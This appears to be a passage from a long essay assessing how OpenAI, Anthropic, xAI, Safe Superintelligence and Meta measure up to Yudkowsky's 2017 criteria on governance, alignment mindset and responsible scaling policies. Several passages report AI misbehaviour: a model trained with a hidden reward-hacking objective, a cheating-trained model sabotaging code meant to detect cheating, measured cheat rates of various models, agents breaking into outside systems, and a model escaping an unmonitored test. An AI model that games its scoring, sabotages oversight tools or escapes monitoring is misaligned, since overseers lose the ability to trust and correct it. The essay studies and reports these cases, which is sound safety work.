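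The most detailed accusations came from inside the company. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to the independent directors, because he thought Altman would otherwise find a way to make the discussions disappear. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. She testified that Altman said opposite things to different people, but that she had still wanted him to remain chief executive.

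One accusation in the memo directly concerned safety. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about whether a colleague thought GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, should go through an internal safety review. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, never checked it with the colleague, and did not know whether the model had been reviewed. Musk's lawyers put a stronger version to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom they were paying $1,500 an hour. He said that if Altman had released the model without a review and misled others about it, a board could not accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe.

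Altman denied the charge of dishonesty, saying "I was not trying to deceive the board" and speaking of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

No court has assessed the sworn testimony or decided who was right. On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors therefore did not have to consider whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. The claims still open in the case mostly concern competition between OpenAI and xAI, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary.

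### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to hand the whole business to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have done charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed for changes, and OpenAI completed a different restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the new company and kept formal control.

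The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) set out the nonprofit's powers. A coalition of critics examined the limits of those powers in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| What the nonprofit can do | What limits it |
|---|---|
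| Appoint all the company's directors, and remove them | Two-thirds of the shareholders can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months |
| Halt a model's release through its Safety and Security Committee, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | An unpublished document of September 2024 apparently defines the committee's powers |
| Hold the company's directors to the mission alone on safety and security | In other decisions they may weigh shareholders' interests |
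| Veto changes to the company's mission | The nonprofit's board could give up the special shares that carry this veto |

The nonprofit also lost one way of keeping AGI off the market, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer end when OpenAI reaches AGI. The nonprofit will receive more shares if the company's share price rises tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the safety committee towards speed.

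A critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board arguably tried to do so when it fired Altman, and the failure of that attempt supports Weissman's conclusion better than a lack of attempts would.

The nonprofit and the company have almost the same directors, so a nonprofit director who wanted to restrain the company would often be on the company's board too. California required one more director, besides the committee's chair, to serve only the nonprofit. OpenAI met this condition on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the restructuring's first year, two of the 11 directors now serve only the nonprofit.

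Christiano's appointment matters more than a single board seat usually would, because in 2017 Yudkowsky named him as the only person besides himself and Soares whom he could imagine in technical command of a project. But at OpenAI Christiano is one director with a seat on the safety committee, which is far from technical command. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

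The committee has the final say on releases, including that of GPT-6 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). Its chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, had by then said nothing publicly about OpenAI's agents breaking into outside computer systems. Outsiders therefore know little about how the committee uses its power, or whether it has ever overruled management. A veto over one release is probably easier to use than the power to fire a chief executive, since few employees would resign over a delay. But investors would still have most of the leverage they had in 2023 if the committee blocked a release they badly wanted.

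### Was it a failure of control or of competence?

One case partly supports the claim that boards would fail to control their labs. OpenAI's directors had legal control, but the people who could take the company's staff to Microsoft had practical control. Yudkowsky had drawn that distinction in a text published about a year and a half earlier.

But he misjudged who the danger would be. He feared that a careless board would overrule careful technicians. At OpenAI, the directors tried to restrain the chief executive, and the technical staff defeated them with the backing of the largest investor. His proposed remedy, a contract giving control to the alignment researchers, might not have helped either. It would have given control to Sutskever's team, and Sutskever himself signed the letter.

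Other people see mainly a badly handled dismissal. The directors fired a popular chief executive without giving an example of what he had done, and then could not satisfy even the successor they had picked. Sutskever said under oath that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. On this view, a better-prepared board might have succeeded. The episode also provides little evidence about safety, since the review found no safety motive.

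The directors complained that they could not rely on what Altman told them. A board in that position cannot oversee safety either, so their complaint is relevant to safety even though safety was not their motive for removing him.

The behaviour of the best-informed people is better evidence for choosing between the two readings. Sutskever had written the case against Altman and Murati had supplied much of it, so both understood it without a better public explanation. Both still supported his return, and both said they feared for the company's survival. This suggests that the threat of a mass departure mattered more than the poor explanation. However, Murati did press the directors for a fuller justification, and a detailed public account, which they never tried giving, might have kept enough employees from signing to make the threat less serious.

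Many of the accusations became public later. Toner made some of them in a podcast interview in May 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* published a detailed account of the firing in March 2025, and the trial added sworn testimony in 2026. Altman kept his job, but this is only weak evidence that an explanation would have failed in November 2023, because by the time the details came out OpenAI had a different board and the crisis was over.

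The commercial baseline predicts the outcome at least as well as Yudkowsky did. Anyone who has watched successful founders outlast their boards would have expected a chief executive with a hit product, a loyal staff and a rich partner to prevail over four directors who controlled none of these. The likelihood ratio for Yudkowsky's view against this baseline is about 1, or a little lower because he pointed to the wrong threat. The crisis is stronger evidence against the view that the nonprofit's legal powers would hold once billions of dollars depended on the company.

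## Anthropic and the other labs founded after 2017

Besides judging OpenAI in 2017, Yudkowsky made a forecast about labs that did not exist yet. He wrote that whenever somebody persuaded another "research-rich person or organization or government" to start an AGI project, there was a "horrifically strong default" that the project would have an inadequate alignment mindset "unless something extra-ordinary happens".

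Four prominent projects have started after 2017: Anthropic in 2021, xAI in 2023, Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Anthropic is the hardest to reconcile with the forecast, because its founders cared about alignment before they started the company.

### The split from OpenAI

Yudkowsky had sketched how a wealthy person might get a serious project out of OpenAI. He would take the researchers who could pass screening, begin by "refounding a separate organization" with them, and recruit from there. Three years later, a group of OpenAI researchers did something similar without his screening. Dario Amodei, the vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020, and others went with him. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* names the seven founders of Anthropic as Amodei, his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher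 Olah. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had also given money to MIRI, led the first investment.

Amodei told *Fortune* in 2023 that the group had believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that they would also need alignment or safety. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that the group had left because of Microsoft's investment. He said it was unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own.

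The first of those beliefs matters as much as the second. Brown was the lead author of the GPT-3 paper, and Kaplan and McCandlish had led OpenAI's research on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. The new lab therefore began with some of the people who knew the most about building large models. In 2022 So8res wrote that a team must avoid, among other things, "splintering or schisming" that spreads AGI technology to other organisations.

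Between them, Yudkowsky and Soares objected to both of the researchers' options, staying in a hopeless project or leaving to create a competitor. The two texts don't quite contradict each other, because Soares was writing about a team in the middle of developing AGI, and OpenAI in 2020 was well short of that. OpenAI had also published GPT-3's design and the scaling laws by then, so Anthropic's founders took skill and experience with them more than secrets.

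### Holding back a model, then leading the field

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but did not release it then. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a statement published in March 2023, Anthropic said that it had preferred to use the model for safety research, and that it was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had shrunk. It also said that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

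Anthropic had a chatbot before the public had heard of ChatGPT, but by keeping Claude private it gave up the chance to launch first. *The Atlantic* reported in November 2023 that word of Anthropic's chatbot had reached OpenAI, whose leaders then told staff to launch one of their own within weeks. If that account is right, Claude helped prompt the release that started the public race, even though Anthropic was holding it back.

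People have since argued about what exactly Anthropic promised. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly understood from Amodei that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Anthropic never published such a commitment, and the statement of March 2023 expresses a wish about the pace of progress, with no rule attached. A month after that statement, *TechCrunch* described a pitch to investors in which Anthropic planned a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. It told them that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. (With leads that last weeks, this has not come true.)

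In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said the model beat GPT-4 on most of the usual benchmarks. Many people in the AI safety community felt misled. Since then Anthropic has often had the leading public model, including in November 2026.

Anthropic still restricts some releases, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model had found thousands of unknown software flaws and written working attacks on them, sometimes for less than $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, and the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend the model within days on national security grounds.

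Anthropic once hesitated to advance AI progress but now plans to speed it up. Its share-sale prospectus describes "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads this as the core of the business plan. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to close the loop.

### Who controls Anthropic

In September 2023 Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and would gradually gain the power to elect most of its board. The trustees choose their own successors. Christiano was one of the first five trustees but left in 2024 to work for the US government.

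In October 2026 the trust was entitled to fill four of Anthropic's seven board seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Common shareholders filled two, held by the Amodeis, and investors with preferred shares filled one. One of the trust's seats was vacant, so it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust's directors therefore could not outvote the other three if he sided against them.

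Anthropic's governance as a listed company includes a new body for its founders. Each founder has one vote on how to use a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The trust keeps its right to elect and remove most directors, but it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Because the trust elects a majority of the board, Anthropic is also exempt from a stock exchange rule requiring an independent nominating committee, and it has put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

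Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to thezvi, who thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. OpenAI's staff beat the board by threatening to leave, while Anthropic's staff could join the founders and overrule the trust by a vote. This power might protect the company from trustees who don't understand AI, or the founders from trustees who understand it well and want to stop them. Outsiders can't tell which is more likely, because the trust agreement is not public and no dispute between the trust and the management has come to light.

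The arrangement seems to shield the leadership from ordinary investors. That will matter if the company spends its first years on the stock market asking them for patience, as The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts.

### Alignment research

Anthropic publishes more alignment research than most labs, and much of it is about finding faults in its own models. In March 2025 its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known errors in the automated systems that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed could only talk to the model, without access to its weights or training data.

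In a study published in November 2025, researchers trained a model on programming tasks on which it could cheat. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly elsewhere. When asked to write code to detect such cheating, it sabotaged the work 12 per cent of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

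Both results would be useful to anyone training a model, but they don't test the hardest case. The teams in the first study knew they were looking for a planted flaw, and neither model was clever enough to defeat a determined investigation. Yudkowsky would want to know what happens when the model is smarter than the people inspecting it.

### Anthropic on the six dimensions

Yudkowsky's own grades give a more exact answer than a general impression of Anthropic does.

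| Dimension | Grade the public evidence supports | What is missing or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Token by the letter, perhaps improving in spirit | A contract giving alignment researchers control of the technology; what each director believes about alignment |
| Closure | Improving | Whether all staff agree with secrecy, and how well it holds |
| Opsec | Between improving and adequate | Protection against a state that targets the company |
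| Common good commitment | Improving, with parts of adequate | An explicit long-run goal for the company itself |
| Alignment mindset | Improving | A shared belief that alignment is terribly hard; a technical leader whom Yudkowsky would accept |
| Resources | Improving | A lead of a year or more |

Anthropic's founders have the votes and take alignment seriously, which is better than Yudkowsky expected of a company. But his "adequate" grade for command covers every director. KSL reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They may understand the danger very well, but neither has said much in public that would show whether they do. Nobody knows whether the board would let technical staff erase a model.

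The grade for closure depends partly on why the labs kept their work secret. OpenAI and Google gave mainly commercial reasons, while Anthropic gave the reason Yudkowsky wanted labs to give. Amodei also told Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that Anthropic limits how many people know about each of its most valuable training methods.

Anthropic's record on the common good is mixed. Its founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity. It refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models and lost a contract over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. However, the Future of Life Institute also reports that Amodei was pressed on Anthropic's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed about 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but said that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.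 The "adequate" grade calls for moral humility, and a company with that humility would presumably want to know how its system had been used.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a document describing the character it wants Claude to have. Anthropic said that, if no universal ethics exists, Claude should be good by the ideals that humanity's moral traditions would converge on by growing in ways their followers endorsed. This is close to coherent extrapolated volition, although it is an instruction to Claude and does not bind Anthropic.

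On alignment mindset, Anthropic meets the standard for "improving", which requires safety research that is neither obvious nor wrong and leaders with ordinary paranoia. It does not meet several requirements of the next grade that outsiders can check. One is that everyone on the project expects alignment to be terrifically hard. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that alignment might turn out easy, hard or impossible and that it would plan for each case. In 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going very badly at 25 per cent, which is high but far below Soares's 90 per cent. Another requirement is that the project aim for the least capable AGI that could prevent a disaster, but Anthropic sells general models to the public and intends to use them to build stronger ones.

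Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026 and some 5,300 employees by September, according to thezvi. But Yudkowsky cared about the lead a lab could gain from its money, and Anthropic is one of several close competitors.

### What the pessimists say, and the founders' reply

In September 2025 Yudkowsky told *The New York Times* that OpenAI's management was noticeably worse than the other labs' and that some of Anthropic's employees were noticeably better. He said these differences didn't matter, and that the law should treat all the companies the same and shut them down. In late 2021 he had also predicted that Olah, who specializes in working out what happens inside neural networks, would get far too little done far too late.

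Anthropic's founders reply that powerful AI is coming whether or not they build it, so it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. They also argue that some safety problems appear only in the largest models, so a lab has to build those models to study them. Finally, they say that a successful careful lab can push competitors to copy its practices, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In the January 2026 document, the company conceded that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be developing AI more cautiously and with less commercial pressure.

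Much of this dispute is about where humanity is on Yudkowsky's logistic success curve. Near the bottom, where the chance of success is very low, a lab that is more careful than its rivals makes no noticeable difference, and adding another competitor only does harm. Further up, the same care could help a great deal.

The other disagreement is about influence. There is at least some evidence that Anthropic has influenced its competitors, both toward caution and away from it. Its first responsible scaling policy encouraged other labs to write their own. But its unreleased chatbot seems to have hurried OpenAI, and one reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic's later retreat from the policy had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

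### xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Meta

Musk founded xAI in 2023. He argued that an AI built to seek the truth would keep humanity around because people are interesting. Yudkowsky had complained in 2017 that Larry Page, a founder of Google, expected AGI to be friendly automatically, and from Yudkowsky's point of view Musk was making much the same mistake. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, then one of the strongest models, without the usual report on its safety tests. It published one the following month.

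Sutskever and two colleagues founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. Its only product was to be a safe superintelligence, and the founders said this would insulate them from short-term commercial pressure. They also planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. The company had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. By the end of that year it had released no model and published almost nothing about its safety methods, and one of the three founders had left for Meta.

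Meta Superintelligence Labs is a reorganisation of Meta's existing research, led by Alexandr Wang, who came from the data company Scale AI. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, wrote in July 2025 that he wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. Yudkowsky had said that projects run by people who want an AGI in every household did not earn even the "token" grade for command.

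The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The experts did not grade Safe Superintelligence.

| Area | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | D+ | F |
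| Information sharing | B+ | D+ | D |
| Overall | C+ | D+ | F |

Anthropic's C+ was the highest overall grade of the nine. Meta, credited with a more detailed safety framework, had risen from sixth place in the previous edition to fourth, and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, or of anything linking worrying test results to release decisions.

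These grades mostly measure what companies disclose. The institute says it cannot assess how well companies protect model weights and may undervalue safety culture. It also gives companies credit for answering its own survey. The institute has some awkward connections, since Tallinn co-founded it and Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, but outside experts set the grades.

Other measures support xAI's low standing more than they support Anthropic's lead. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities compile, gave xAI 14 points out of 100 and placed Anthropic and Meta in the middle of the ranking, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

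The security company Gray Swan tests how often models cheat to get a good score. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1 per cent of the time and xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 per cent. Gray Swan's co-founder, Zico Kolter, chairs OpenAI's safety committee. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than Grok, at 62.8 per cent, although Google DeepMind ranked third on the institute's index. A lab's published practices are therefore a poor guide to how often any one of its models will cheat.

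### Could a new lab have proved Yudkowsky wrong?

By Yudkowsky's own grades, his forecast was borne out for Anthropic, xAI and Meta, but it can't be scored for Safe Superintelligence, which discloses too little. xAI and Meta closely match his description of projects started by very rich men who had heard the warnings and drew their own conclusions. However, the commercial baseline predicts both equally well.

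Anthropic doesn't fit either view as well. It kept its first product off the market for most of a year and let outsiders elect most of its board, which an ordinary company probably wouldn't have done. Yudkowsky was right that it would fall short of "adequate", but nearly everyone who understood that grade would have agreed. He gave readers little reason to expect that a new lab would clear "improving" on most dimensions within five years. As a guess, he would have put the chance of that at 40 per cent, and somebody who expected concern about AI risk to spread among researchers would have put it at 70 per cent. Those figures give a likelihood ratio of about 0.6, which is mild evidence against him. Anthropic has since built leading models and made plans to automate AI research, so it now looks more like what the commercial baseline would predict.

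Yudkowsky's forecast allowed for an "extra-ordinary" event, and he said he had in mind a project that trusted him or Soares, with some hope for one led by Christiano. Anthropic was none of these, so the exception does not cover it. If Anthropic had acquired an adequate alignment mindset, it would have refuted the forecast.

Outsiders could have checked part of that refutation. They could have seen whether a lab declared that it was building only the minimal AGI, put its best alignment researcher in charge of all technical work, and had leaders who agreed that the task was terrifically hard. No lab is known to have done all three. But outsiders had no way to check whether the researcher in charge had the deep skill that Yudkowsky demanded, so a new lab could have proved him wrong on that point only if he agreed that it had.

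## Responsible scaling policies and other written commitments

In September 2023, Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, its most specific promise of caution, which set out when it would stop training more powerful models. OpenAI, Google and others followed with their own policies. Many of the same companies also signed promises to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Written promises are easier to assess than most lab conduct because anyone can compare them with what the lab did next and with later versions.

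### How the 2023 policy worked

Version 1.0 of the policy covered only catastrophes that a model would directly cause, with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic borrowed the policy's structure from biosafety rules, which require laboratories to take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. The policy placed a chess program at AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1) and Claude 2, then the company's best model, at ASL-2.

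A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. It would also reach ASL-3 by passing half of a set of tests for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to make the weights hard to steal before it trained such a model. Before release, expert testers had to try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from it.

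The procedure went as follows.

1. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch later improvements. (Effective compute is the computing power that the same result would have taken without better training methods.)
2. If the tests showed warning signs and the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training.
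3. If the safeguards were not ready, it would pause training and examine how dangerous the model was.
4. If the tests had been too sensitive, it could write new ones and resume. Otherwise it had to stay paused until it had defined the next level and put the measures for containing the model in place.
5. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock access to the weights at once, and its leaders would decide whether to delete them.

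Anthropic also left a margin for error by aiming to set the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. A model that just missed the trigger at one test would have four times as much effective compute by the next, which is still about two-thirds of the dangerous amount.

The fifth step is fairly close to Yudkowsky's 2017 request that technical leaders have a way ready to erase the disks. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

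But the policy had large gaps. Anthropic had not defined ASL-4, though it promised in its announcement to write the measures for that level before reaching ASL-3. The company also conceded that nobody could yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. A test might therefore miss a dangerous ability, in which case the procedure would never start.

### What supporters and critics expected

*RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023) made the best-known case for such policies a few weeks later. Evan Hubinger had spent three years as a research fellow at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, where he helped draft the policy. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have a condition in mind for ending it, and should ask labs and governments to adopt that condition as a rule. He also thought people would more easily agree now to strict rules that applied only to future models, because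 labs give up possible future profits more readily than present ones.

Hubinger described one way this might end well, though he said he did not necessarily expect it to happen by default. Labs would promise to stop at certain capabilities, and governments would turn the promises into law. By the time models were capable of taking over, researchers would have learned to check a model's safety by understanding how it works inside. A lab whose model failed that check would have to solve the problem before continuing.

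MIRI's writers were less impressed. Soares reviewed the labs' safety policies at the end of October 2023, for a British government summit on AI safety. He found none close to adequate, but thought some were importantly better than others and that most of the companies were at least not denying the main risks. Yudkowsky was by then asking governments to stop all large training runs, rather than have each lab administer its own pause. In November 2024 MIRI's technical governance team published a paper arguing that tests can prove an AI model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, a limit Anthropic had already conceded.

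Other sceptics answered Hubinger in the comments under *RSPs are pauses done right*. One wrote that, judging only by its language, Anthropic's policy was "an excuse to continue scaling while being respectably cautious". Another objected that the policies assumed labs could safely keep scaling until a test gave a warning. He trusted nobody's intuition enough to put the chance of human extinction below 1 per cent for each tenfold increase in computing power. He pointed out that a 1 per cent chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths among people who never agreed to the risk. Hubinger shared one of the critics' worries, that governments might think a policy was adequate when it wasn't.

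*Responsible Scaling Policies are risk management done wrong* compared the policies with ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk, and accused their authors of overselling them.

Supporters expected the policies to constrain the labs and to give governments something to build on, while sceptics expected the labs to use the policies as cover while they kept scaling. Neither side gave probabilities, and MIRI's writers did not predict that a lab would rewrite its policy when following it was about to become burdensome. Any such prediction has to be inferred from their older texts, such as Yudkowsky's warning in *Six Dimensions* against relying on a mission statement.

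### How Anthropic's promise changed

The policy's main sentence about pausing survived for nearly two and a half years, while its treatment of competitors changed much sooner.

| Version | On pausing | On competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" when safeguards fall behind | Another company's dangerous model "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic risk; Anthropic might loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency |
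| 2.0, October 2024 | Keeps the promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | On the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Delays if it is ahead, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", or if its competitors have all shown strong safeguards and it has not |

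In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm ..." safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change to this commitment as a collective action problem. The company argued that if one careful lab paused while others continued, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab could no longer do useful safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

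In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Mr. Topaz worried more about a competitor than about his own system. Anthropic's argument has the same structure, although Anthropic took the danger of its own system far more seriously than he did. The argument may be sound. If three equally capable labs are racing and one stops, the world still gets the dangerous model, perhaps a few weeks later. But this was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise knowing it had competitors.

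Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, has disputed that Anthropic ever promised so much. A comment under Hubinger's post quotes him as saying "That was never the intent" about the idea that a lab would pause whatever others did. The company's statements from 2023 make this hard to accept. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic said it was adopting its rules unilaterally and called the promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. Version 1.0 made an exception only for an emergency, such as a rogue state on the way to causing a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would have had to consult governments first.

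Williams and Freund, writing for the AI governance research centre GovAI, are more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause. They think it had three options. It could have paused as promised and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used the 2024 exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could admit that it would not pause alone. They prefer the admission, though they worry that other companies will now weaken their own policies and offer nothing in return.

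Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had and promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, including some models it uses only internally. It also published a list of safety goals, which it described as public goals rather than hard commitments. In the April 2026 revision, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the outside reviewers of the risk reports. Still, Williams and Freund point out that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and mostly decides what to leave out.

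The timing of version 3.0 favours the sceptics. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of misalignment. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one, at which AI would compress two years of progress into one. It did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although the old threshold had not required this.

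### The policies of OpenAI and Google

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if its rating with safeguards in place was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

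OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025. It simplified the ratings to two thresholds, High and Critical, and Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that it no longer counted mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk did not rise. OpenAI said it would announce any adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The clause resembles the exception Anthropic had introduced six months earlier, but has more conditions.

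Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In the February 2025 revision, the company wrote that some safeguards would do society little good unless every relevant developer adopted them, and that whether it adopted them itself might depend on what other developers did.

By the spring of 2025, the three leading labs had all made at least some of their promises depend on what their competitors did. None is known to have used these exceptions, and a lab may never need to, because it can change its policy instead.

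### When the policies cost something

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It was not sure that the model had reached the threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore strengthened its security and added programs that screen conversations and block help with such weapons. Williams and Freund report that Karnofsky has stressed how much effort these measures took.

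OpenAI made a similar decision that July, when it treated ChatGPT Agent, a product that could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, as its first model with High capability in biology. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, but it switched on the safeguards as a precaution.

The most demanding case came in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September and began a limited release two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meanwhile paused a significant part of its research on Astra and cybersecurity until the work could meet a tougher security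 standard.

OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards strict enough for that level. When Astra approached the threshold, OpenAI began rewriting the framework, and the revision seems to have made the rules stricter. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI now requires real-time monitoring of a model's output during the most capable training runs, which takes about 20 per cent more computing power. OpenAI also admitted that the model that escaped from a test had not been monitored at all. But outsiders can check little when a company writes the standard while trying to meet it.

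These cases count against the view that the policies were only for show. Each led a lab to spend money or effort on safeguards, and Anthropic and OpenAI both acted before they had proof of danger. In all three cases the lab then released the model, so the policies have so far determined how a lab releases a model more than whether it releases one.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They agreed to set thresholds above which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

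METR reported in March 2025 that ten of the 16 had produced a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. By that count, the other six had missed the deadline: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the six, Mistral and Zhipu matter most for the spread of capable models because they release the weights of many of their models. xAI met the deadline only with a draft that applied to future models. It promised a final version within three months and published one in August, about three months late.

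In August 2025 sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul promises, because it had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published the first details of its safety tests only about three weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is also hard to reconcile with the company's commitment in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. That commitment has no exception for a company with reckless competitors. A defender could answer that each company sets its own thresholds, so Anthropic was free to redefine what it would tolerate, but that reading would make the commitment nearly impossible to break.

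### Scoring the White House commitments

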